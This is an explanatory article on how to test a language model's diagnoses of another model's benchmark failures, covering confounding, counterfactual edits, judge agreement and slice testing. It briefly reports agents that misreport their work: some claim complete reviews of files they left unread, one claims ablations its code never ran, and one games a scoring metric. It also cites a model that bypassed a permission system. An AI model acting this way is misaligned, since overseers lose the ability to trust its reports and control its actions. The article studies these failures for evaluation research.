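# Checking a language model's diagnosis of another model's failures

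## What an automated diagnosis claims and when it is faithful

Developers usually test a language model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and get a score that shows how often the model fails. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a benchmark can show when a model fails, and sometimes what kind of failure it is, without explaining why the failure occurs or how to fix it. So developers have begun to give the results to a second language model, the diagnosing model, and ask it to explain the failures of the first, the target model. A diagnosis is a statement in words about where the target model fails, why, or what would fix it.

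*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. It uses a language model to label each benchmark question with the skill it tests, groups the questions into a tree of broader and narrower skills, and lists the skills on which the target model scores badly. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. A single average hides a gap like that. A written description of the gap gives a developer something to act on, but it can be convincing and still be wrong.

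### Location, cause and remedy

Suppose a diagnosing model reads a maths model's results on 1,000 word problems and reports, "It fails on word problems with mixed units because it loses track of conversions; train it on more of them." This diagnosis makes a claim about location (accuracy is low on problems that mix, say, centimetres and metres), a claim about cause (losing track of conversions produces the errors) and a claim about remedy (training on more of these problems will help). Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, so confirming the location doesn't confirm the cause or the remedy.

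Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 problems mix units, and that 80 of those 100 are long, compared with 180 of the other 900. Suppose also that the target model solves half of the long problems and nine tenths of the short ones, whether or not they mix units. It then solves 58 of the 100 mixed-unit problems (40 long and 18 short) and 738 of the other 900, or 82%. The location claim is true, by a margin of 24 points, but the claim about the cause is false, because the gap comes entirely from length. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor is associated with both the suspected cause and the failure, and makes one appear to cause the other. The remedy might still work, because new mixed-unit problems would mostly be long and would give the model practice with length.

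Length is a plausible cause of failure. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, tested five models on 607 expert-written maths problems and found that longer problem statements went with more failures. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.28 out of a possible 1. They call their result descriptive, since a longer problem may contain harder mathematics, and they warn that length could confound other comparisons. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it varied the length itself. Accuracy fell on maths and other tasks, even when the extra text was blank space.

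The usual defence is to compare cases that match on the other possible cause. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of maths problems rewritten in emotional language, had to rule out added length as the cause of the drop in accuracy. It compared the emotional rewrites with merely wordier ones of matched length, and only the emotional ones lowered accuracy. It also found failures on rewrites shorter than the original, which extra length cannot explain. In the invented example, the same comparison would expose the error, because the target model solves half of the long problems whether or not the units are mixed.

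Other combinations are possible. The diagnosis can name a real cause but the wrong location, for example if the target model occasionally omits a unit conversion but still scores above its average on mixed-unit problems because they are otherwise easy. The remedy can also fail when the cause and location are both right. If the model converts correctly whenever it writes the conversion out, more training problems may not help, and a line in the prompt telling it to write out conversions would help more.

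The failure that a diagnosis locates can also be an artefact of the scoring. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested five systems on the same quantities written in different notations. On scientific notation, they scored between 0.5% and 35% under strict scoring. Most of the apparent errors came from a mismatch with the parser, the program that extracts the answer from the text. After an audit of the responses, the systems' scores rose to between 89% and 99.6%. A diagnosing model that saw only the strict scores would have had good reason to report a severe weakness.

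### Ruling out other explanations

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions about models using a three-rung ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, such as whether mixed units and errors occur together. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether the error rate changes when someone changes the units. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, such as whether the target model would have solved a problem it got wrong if every length had been in metres. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A table of scores by topic is evidence only of association, so it cannot support a claim that the model fails because of something, which needs evidence from at least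 the middle rung.

It is unusually easy to test what causes a language model's failures. A tester can change "120 cm" to "1.2 m", leave everything else alone, and run the problem again, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Changing one feature of the input and rerunning the model is called a counterfactual edit. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for informative counterfactual edits.

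Edits and remedies both need a control group, a set of cases that gets the same treatment except for the one change being tested. If the tester also tidied the wording while changing the units, the tidying alone might raise accuracy. Tidying a second batch in the same way, but leaving its mixed units in place, measures that effect. Almost any further maths training might help the target model, so the remedy should be compared with training a copy of the model on the same number of problems of other kinds.

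An apparent weakness can also be due to chance. The diagnosing model forms its diagnosis from a set of scored examples, called the profiling set, so those same examples cannot be used to confirm it. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 12 or fewer questions right on about 3% of random batches of 20. If a benchmark is split into 100 groups of that size, about three will look like weaknesses by chance. Testing the diagnosis on held-out data addresses this problem, because those examples played no part in forming the diagnosis or in building or choosing the fix. Unlike a real weakness, one that appeared by chance will usually not reappear in the held-out data.

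### Plausible, faithful and useful

A diagnosis is faithful if it is true of the target model, meaning that the weakness exists or the named cause does produce the failures. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep the two apart. They were writing about explanations of the reasoning behind a model's prediction, but their main argument also applies to diagnoses. People reading an explanation can judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

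A diagnosis is useful if acting on it improves something, such as the target model's score or the time an engineer takes to find a fault. It can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more sensible than the highlighted punctuation, so they would trust the right answers more and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decides. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a milder case. At the company Westermo, language-model agents wrote reports on software tests that had failed overnight, and engineers valued the log evidence in them even when they rejected the proposed root cause. Similarly, the gains from following the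 system's advice in *QualEval* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) directly show that the advice was useful, although the paper offers them as support for the system's faithfulness.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so a strict test will always find some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think we should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, and on which tasks and inputs. For example, a diagnosis that blames lost conversions would still be useful if they accounted for two thirds of the errors on lengths and almost none of those on currencies. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because existing tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across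 tasks and models.

### Where the diagnosing model gets its evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is what the target model has already produced, either a table of questions, answers and scores or a set of transcripts, which record what the model received, wrote and did in each run. Scores can locate a weakness, and outputs sometimes hold good clues to its cause. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, one system, Mistral Small 4, still gave 301 wrong answers on a unit-conversion task after the audit, and 265 of them were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. One would expect this pattern from a model that gives a number of centimetres as an answer in metres, and it is about as close as real data come to the invented diagnosis. Even so, the paper cautions that outputs do not identify the mechanism inside the model.

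Transcripts that include written reasoning seem to offer more evidence about a failure, but *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this reasoning can leave out factors that decided the answer. A botched conversion in the transcript is worth investigating, but the conversion step may still be at fault if the transcript shows no such error. The diagnosing model may also not have read all the material. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with required files and found that they left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

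A diagnosing model with access to the target model can also test it on new inputs. Asking the target model why it got a problem wrong only produces another plausible text, open to the same doubts. Edited inputs are much better evidence, because they are interventions and can separate the effect of mixed units from that of problem length. They show which features of the input matter. If the errors vanish when all lengths are given in metres, then mixed units do cause them, but "loses track of conversions" is still only one possible explanation of how.

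In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different account. They asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If a model first converted both quantities to a common scale, its preferences should follow the converted sizes. For one of the models, on close comparisons of metric lengths, the converted sizes explained less than 4% of the variation in its preferences, while two crude cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 76%. Manipulating the internal representations of those cues also shifted the models' answers more than manipulating the alternatives did. So these models may have no conversion step to lose track of. They are small models on a bare comparison task, and a larger model that writes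 out its working on a word problem may well convert. Still, the diagnosis that sounds most natural to a person who learned conversions at school could describe a procedure the target model never carries out.

The remaining source is the target model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from them, and newer tools translate activations into words. Reading activations is still observation, on the lowest rung of the ladder, even though they seem a natural place to look for an internal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues stress that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can find in it. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

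Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools of this kind, which read a target model's activations, by having a language model predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the target's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the changes that did alter behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases. Sasaki and colleagues' method differs from these tools because it intervenes on the model by changing its activations.

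### Why convincing text is cheap, and what it can cost

A language model can write a fluent explanation without running any tests, and can write a false one as easily as a true one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) show how strong this tendency can be. They gave five models from that year short series of numbers and asked for the regularity in each series. When the numbers were random, the models said so only 12.8% of the time, and otherwise mostly offered rules that did not fit. Adding a sentence that allowed "random" as an answer raised the figure to 75.8%.

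Current models are probably better at number series, but the request "explain why the target model fails on these problems" also presupposes that there is something to explain. Allowing "no clear pattern" as an answer is a sensible and easy precaution.

Automatic grading does not necessarily catch unfaithful explanations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) took networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and used a common tool to split their activations into features. Explanations of those features scored surprisingly close to explanations of features from a fully trained network. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) see a related danger that agents analysing scientific data will quickly produce many plausible analyses while nobody runs the experiments that could refute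 them.

A wrong diagnosis most obviously wastes money. A team that believes the mixed-units diagnosis will pay for new problems and a training run, but if length was the cause, the model may still fail on every long problem about anything else. Wrong diagnoses also waste repair work, and the Westermo study warns that plausible but incorrect conclusions could misdirect investigations.

The harm is harder to see in safety reports. AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and some of these explain why the model misbehaved in a test. In a summary of their work for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues cite the claim that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. They note that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and reading the model's activations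 does not test that counterfactual. They recommend treating causal claims from tools that read activations as "suggestive evidence". A reader who takes the claim as settled may conclude that a dangerous tendency was a misunderstanding.

### The check that can refute each claim

Lee and colleagues ask that explanations of models be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. The mixed-units diagnosis meets this standard once someone splits it into individual claims, because each claim has its own test.

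| Claim | Check | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Location: accuracy is low on mixed-unit problems | Score the target model on held-out problems with and without mixed units, and inspect the scoring | Accuracy on mixed units is no lower, or the "errors" are correct answers in an unexpected format |
| Cause: lost conversions produce the errors | Put every quantity in a problem into one unit, keep length and wording the same, and rerun | The errors are as frequent as before |
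| Remedy: more such training problems will help | Train one copy of the model on mixed-unit problems and another on equally many other problems, then compare them on held-out data | The first copy improves no more than the second |

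## What agreement among readers, experts and model judges can show

Every check in that table requires new runs of the target model, and the last one requires two training runs. Most people who receive a diagnosis start with easier checks. They ask a colleague whether it sounds right, have a second language model rate it, run the diagnosing model again to see whether it gives the same diagnosis, or compare the diagnosis with an expert's. These checks all measure agreement, which can be high even when the diagnosis is false. In the invented example, ten careful readers who see only the target model's accuracy with and without mixed units may well all wrongly accept mixed units as the cause, because those two figures don't show how long the problems are.

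### Whether a reader finds it convincing

A reader's approval of a diagnosis measures how plausible it seems. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers they could not verify. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Language models have a similar weakness. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings from people and 13,600 from models on 200 commonsense question-answer pairs. Model-written arguments shifted both groups' ratings.

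Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how explanations affect 14 models acting as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and the researchers varied only the accompanying explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any answer. Generic filler written like an explanation did not have this effect, and explanations taken from other questions made the judges much stricter, which suggests that they were responding to the content. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.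 Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question first, gave limited and inconsistent protection. A diagnosis nearly always comes with a supporting argument, so a model that rates one is likely to become more lenient in a similar way.

An explanation can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of a small model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, using a method that had been rated highly for quality in earlier work. The same two models then acted as readers and estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four error sizes. Their accuracy was .479 with the real explanation, .458 with a placebo (the explanation of a different week's forecast) and .450 with no explanation. These differences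 could easily be due to chance. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81, in the same order.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. This is reasonable, although the rise with the placebo fell just short of statistical significance. The accuracy result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the explanations, since there were only 60 forecasts and the readers already had the figures that the explanations put into prose. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the result applies to human readers only by analogy.

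In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the forecaster's inputs and asked the same readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one, because the explanations described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) similarly reports that none of 30 model-written explanations of an energy-grid agent flagged a deliberately injected false reading. The study tested only one size of false reading and did not check whether a simple detector would have caught it.

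A developer can easily test a judge with a placebo diagnosis, which has the form and length of the real one but wrong or unrelated content, such as a report about another model's failures. If the judge rates the placebo as highly as the real diagnosis, its rating is not evidence that the real diagnosis is true.

### Whether a model's report matches a person's notes

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, built a diagnosing system and compared its diagnoses with people's notes on the same failures. The system takes only the outputs that scored badly. For each one, a language model reads the input, the reference answer and the target model's answer, and names the most important problem. The system then takes these problems one at a time, adding each to an existing type or starting a new one. The final report lists each type with its count.

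To test the first step, the researchers annotated 297 failures from 12 datasets, leaving out any with several problems or an apparently wrong reference answer. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the system and the annotator had described the same problem. In a check on 50 cases, strong commercial models agreed with a person on such judgments 85–90% of the time. GPT-4o's descriptions matched the annotators' in 66.3% of cases and the best model's in 68.7%. The rate varied widely by dataset. GPT-4o matched 94% of the time on converting pizza orders into a structured format and 19% on questions from lifestyle forums.

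The counts in the final report were less dependable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o's grouping of the failures scored 0.14 against the annotators' groupings. Mistakes from the first step carried over into the second, and people can also reasonably group the same failures differently.

Some of the mismatches were plain errors by GPT-4o. In one case, the scoring program searched the target model's answer for an exact copy of the reference and found none, because the answer gave a name in English and the reference in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra text in the answer, but extra text would not have stopped the program from finding a copy. Other mismatches are harder to judge. An annotator noted that one answer had stopped at its length limit, while GPT-4o described it as incomplete. Chirkova and colleagues regard both descriptions as correct, but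 a developer who read only GPT-4o's might retrain the model when the fix was to raise the limit.

Current models would probably match people more often than these did, but even a perfect match rate would not establish the cause of a failure. The annotators read the same outputs as the system and did not test causes by rerunning the target models. A match therefore shows that a person drew the same conclusion from the same material.

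Comparing model judges with people is more informative when both use specific criteria than when they give a general rating. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. On criteria about the cause and what to do about it, the models' verdicts matched the people's in 74–88% of cases. However, the model judges were more likely to pass an explanation, and they were often unanimous where people were divided.

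### Whether repeated runs or several models agree

Running the diagnosing model several times shows how stable its output is. If five runs give five different main causes, at least four of them are wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all start from the same mistaken assumption.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions, drawn in batches of 50 per question. A model's agreement with itself only weakly predicted whether its most common answer was correct, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions, but when at least 80% of its answers to one of them agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models also found confident errors.

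Asking several different models should help, because they may make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what the benefit depends on. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the rate at which both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

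If two judges each accept 20% of false diagnoses and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 10.4%. In experiments with 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. With classifiers that read the models' activations, such pairings reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that rate rose slightly.

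Larger panels have the same problem. Under a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise the total above about 2.6. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 votes on the same measure. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time overall and 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed, so unanimity did justify more confidence. But unanimous independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

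*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among a panel of independently trained models can be a better way to choose between candidate solutions than a specialised model that scores each reasoning step. It identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition. Diagnosing models will often fail to meet that condition. For example, several models that read the same table of scores by topic, with no column for length, are likely to make the same mistake about mixed units.

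Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Each judge sees a claim and its opposite separately, for example "putting every length into metres would reduce the errors" and "putting every length into metres would not reduce the errors". A judge that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two judges that each accept both must share an error. But a judge that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so the test will not detect its error.

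### Whether it matches an expert's explanation

An expert's explanation seems a firmer standard than a reader's approval. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used expert explanations to evaluate an agent that explains circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that carry out a task together. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Experts had published explanations of this circuit in two small models, and of circuits for greater-than comparisons, acronyms, the colours of objects, and tracking which box holds which object. Counting the first circuit once for each model, this made six tasks.

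The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 example prompts and the list of components, and studied one component at a time. It could see which earlier words a head attended to and which next words the component's output favoured. It could also intervene by replacing a component's output with the output from a different prompt and observing the effect on the model's prediction. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It gave a final explanation after an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

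GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the experts' descriptions of that circuit. The agent did well, though not perfectly. Claude did about as well in a one-shot version, where it read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments. The comparison covered only final explanations, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses. GPT-5 also had only two to seven descriptions to choose from for each circuit, which makes lucky matches more likely.

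Haklay and colleagues found on closer inspection that some of the experts' explanations were doubtful. Earlier work had labelled one head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Marking the agent wrong for disagreeing with the label would therefore penalise it for an explanation that may be better than the experts'.

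Memory could account for some of the matches. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and described their roles, including all four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. This recall would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, mostly avoided the published terms and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. On the box-tracking task, Claude showed no direct recall, but it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments.

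The researchers tested how much the evidence mattered by mixing the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit with scrambled copies of those results. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Below 70%, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

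Haklay and colleagues then proposed a test that needs no expert. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. The test works as follows:

1. Take two attention heads from the circuit. Each has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what information it passes on.
2. Swap the weights that determine where the heads look, run the model on 40 examples, and measure how much its next-word probabilities change. Do the same for the weights that determine what they pass on.
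3. Average the two changes to get a distance between the heads. A small distance means that they are nearly interchangeable.
4. Repeat this for every pair of heads in the circuit.
5. Check whether the heads that the agent grouped together are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. A standard measure, the silhouette score, expresses this as a number between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

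The researchers ran this test on five of the six circuits. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average score was above random and below the experts' on every circuit. On four of the five, groupings that scored higher also tended to match the experts' more closely, which is some evidence that the test measures something real. But the test checks only the grouping, so an agent that correctly grouped four interchangeable heads and then described their function wrongly would score the same as one that described it correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

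Memory is a risk for ordinary diagnoses too, because a diagnosing model may have read about the weaknesses of well-known models. As a precaution for software agents, *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes asking a model to identify a bug from a description alone, before it has access to the system. A developer could similarly ask the diagnosing model for a diagnosis after giving it only the names of the target model and the benchmark. If this diagnosis closely resembles the real report, the report may depend little on the data.

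### When experts score worse than the automated methods

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared how well explanations of 27 features scored when written by human experts, by an agent that could run experiments, and by a common one-shot tool called Delphi. Features are patterns that a tool extracts from a model's activations. Each is active on only some text, so a good explanation should help a reader predict where the feature will be active. The usual scores measure how well a language model makes these predictions from the explanation, first for whole sentences and then for individual tokens.

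| Source of the explanation | Sentence score | Token score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot (Delphi) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The overall figure also includes a third score, on which the three were nearly level. The experts did worst on these numbers, but Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed 50 of Delphi's explanations by hand and judged that 38% failed on accuracy, scope or clarity. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The human explanation covered all three phrases and got a sentence score of 59%, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", mentioned only the first and got 97.5%. The experts had tried to cover weak and unusual activations as well as strong ones, and the scoring model had trouble applying their qualifications.

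The scores also don't measure what a feature does. About 15% of the features were easier to explain by their effect on the model's next word than by the text that activated them. The agent had a tool for finding such effects but seldom used it, because the findings did not raise its score. In one run it rephrased an explanation 45 times to gain about 2% and investigated no further. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their comparison weak evidence, and they set the criteria that favored the human explanations. A low score can also be a fair criticism, since an explanation that nobody can use to make predictions isn't much help. But anyone who trains or selects a diagnosing model on such a score should expect it to learn to write explanations that the scoring model rates highly.

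### When another opinion adds information

Another opinion is most useful when it rests on different evidence. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates research on the inner workings of models by reading the report, inspecting the code and rerunning it. On 30 pieces of research, the agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that saw only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time on average. The full agent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 they missed. These figures are approximate because the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one reviewed each piece.

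It found problems that no reader, however capable, could discover from the report alone. In one case, an agent's report gave a correlation as if it covered the whole dataset, but the code had used only the first 20 examples. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, Tan (2025) described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes, when their code contained none.

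A developer can get some of this benefit without reruns by giving judges different material. Two runs of the diagnosing model on separate halves of the profiling set are less likely to report the same chance pattern than two runs on the same examples. In the invented example, both runs would still attribute the failures to mixed units, because mixed-unit problems are longer in both halves. A judge given the full problems and their lengths might detect that difference in length.

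Even without new evidence, agreement can filter out obvious errors. Any careful reader who knew the scoring rule could have rejected GPT-4o's claim that extra text had prevented a match. Sometimes agreement is the only check available, for example when a company has withdrawn the target model and only transcripts remain. Readers of long transcripts often disagree about which step went wrong, and without the model nobody can replay the run to settle the question. In such cases it is best to treat the diagnosis as a hypothesis, and anyone who reports it should state what evidence the judges saw and whether they formed their views independently.

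## Checking on fresh cases that the reported weakness exists

If the target model is still available, a tester can check a claim about where it fails by testing the model on questions that the diagnosing model never saw. If the claim is true, the target model should score lower on the kinds of questions where it is said to fail. To run this test, the tester doesn't need to know why the model fails.

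### Turning a description into a test

A slice is the subset of examples that a diagnosis picks out, such as word problems with mixed units. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one in which a model's expected error exceeds its expected error on the whole population by more than a chosen margin, ε. In terms of accuracy:

accuracy on all questions − accuracy in the slice > ε

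A tester can check this in four steps:

1. Write a membership rule that another person could apply. "Struggles with units" is too vague. "The problem gives two quantities of the same kind, such as two lengths, in different units" is usable.
2. Choose ε, the smallest gap that would matter, and the number of questions.
3. Have a labeller, either a person or a model, apply the rule to held-out questions without seeing the target model's answers or scores.
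4. Run the target model on all of these questions and compare the gap with ε.

The labeller must not see the scores because most rules have borderline cases. Under a rule like "requires careful reasoning", almost every problem is borderline. A labeller who knows the model failed on a borderline problem may be more likely to put it in the slice, which can make a gap appear where none exists.

The tester should also say whether the margin applies to the gap between the slice and all questions or between the slice and the remaining questions. If the slice makes up a share s of the questions, the gap to all questions is (1 − s) times the gap to the remaining ones. In the invented example, mixed-unit problems made up a tenth of the questions, so their 24-point gap to the other problems is a 21.6-point gap to all problems. For a slice that covers half the benchmark, the gap to the remaining questions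 is twice the gap to all questions.

Detecting a small gap in accuracy takes many questions. Suppose the target model's true accuracy is 72% in the slice and 82% outside it. Even with 900 questions outside the slice, a standard test at the 5% level needs 150 to 200 questions inside it to detect the gap four times out of five.

### Labelling errors and badly drawn slices

Labelling errors usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the labeller in the invented example misses 20 of the 100 mixed-unit problems and wrongly includes 90 of the other 900. The labelled slice then has 170 problems, more than half of which don't belong there. If the mistakes are unrelated to the target model's results, its accuracy is about 71% inside the labelled slice and 81% outside, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 11. Even a 10% false-alarm rate can greatly shrink the measured gap when the slice is rare.

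Labelling mistakes that are related to difficulty can create a false appearance of weakness. If a labeller tends to admit long problems by mistake, the slice will look weak because of their length, even if the labeller never saw a score. A random sample of labels is therefore worth checking by hand, including some for problems the labeller rejected.

A slice can also be too broad. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that scores badly on algebra overall and on abstract algebra, but well on basic operations. "Algebra" would pass the test above, but a developer who acted on it would put much of their effort into things the model can already do. If a slice is too narrow, there may be few or no fresh questions to test it on, and its description may only list the original failures.

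Some weaknesses affect only part of an answer, so they don't correspond to any set of questions. *CRAFT* (2026) points out that grouping whole prompts can show that a model struggles with a kind of question, but not which part of the answer it got wrong. A model might handle most of a legal question well but fail to apply a statutory exception. CRAFT therefore groups pairs of a prompt and one grading criterion, so a single prompt can count towards several skills. A tester can likewise score each criterion separately and compare the pass rate on the suspect criterion with the pass rate on the others.

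Even on a well-drawn slice, a model may do worse only because the questions are longer or harder. In the invented example, comparing problems of similar length makes the gap disappear. To match on difficulty, a tester can group questions by how many other models solve them. Grouping them by the target model's own results would remove the gap being tested. The unmatched comparison is still useful for finding where the model fails, while the matched one shows whether it does worse there than expected from the questions' length or difficulty.

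### How chance produces a worst category

Diagnosing models usually look through many categories and report the worst, which makes chance a bigger problem than it would be for a single category. Take a benchmark with 40 categories of 25 questions each, and a target model whose true accuracy is 70% in every one. The model will get 17 or 18 questions right in a typical category. The probability that it gets 12 or fewer right in a given category is about 0.0175, so the probability that this happens in at least one of the 40 is

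1 − (1 − 0.0175)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.51

So in about half of such evaluations, a diagnosing model could truthfully report that the model it is checking scored 48% or less in some category, but the expected accuracy on fresh questions from that category is still 70%.

One remedy is to correct the threshold for the number of categories. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of tests, which gives 0.125% per category. A category would then count as a weakness only if the model got 9 or fewer right. This prevents nearly all false alarms, but it also misses real weaknesses. A model with a true accuracy of 50% in a category would score that low only 11% of the time.

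A second sample is often better. The tester keeps the lenient threshold of 12, draws 100 fresh questions for each category where the model scores below it, and reports a weakness only if the model gets 60 or fewer of those right.

| Rule for reporting a category | Chance of at least one false report when all 40 are at 70% | Chance of reporting a category that is really at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer right out of 25 | 51% | 50% |
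| 9 or fewer right out of 25 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 12 or fewer right out of 25, then 60 or fewer out of 100 fresh questions | 1.5% | 49% |

The follow-up takes little extra testing, because an average of only 0.7 categories would reach the second stage by chance alone. It works only once per sample, though. If the tester rewrites the membership rule to fit the new results, the revised claim needs another fresh sample.

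Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, designed a procedure called JANUS for this problem. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether the input is long, and splits the questions into a discovery half and a held-out half. On the discovery half, it measures the gap in error rate between questions with and without each property, and compares that gap with those produced by randomly shuffling the yes/no labels. A property that passes this test must then show a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the held-out half.

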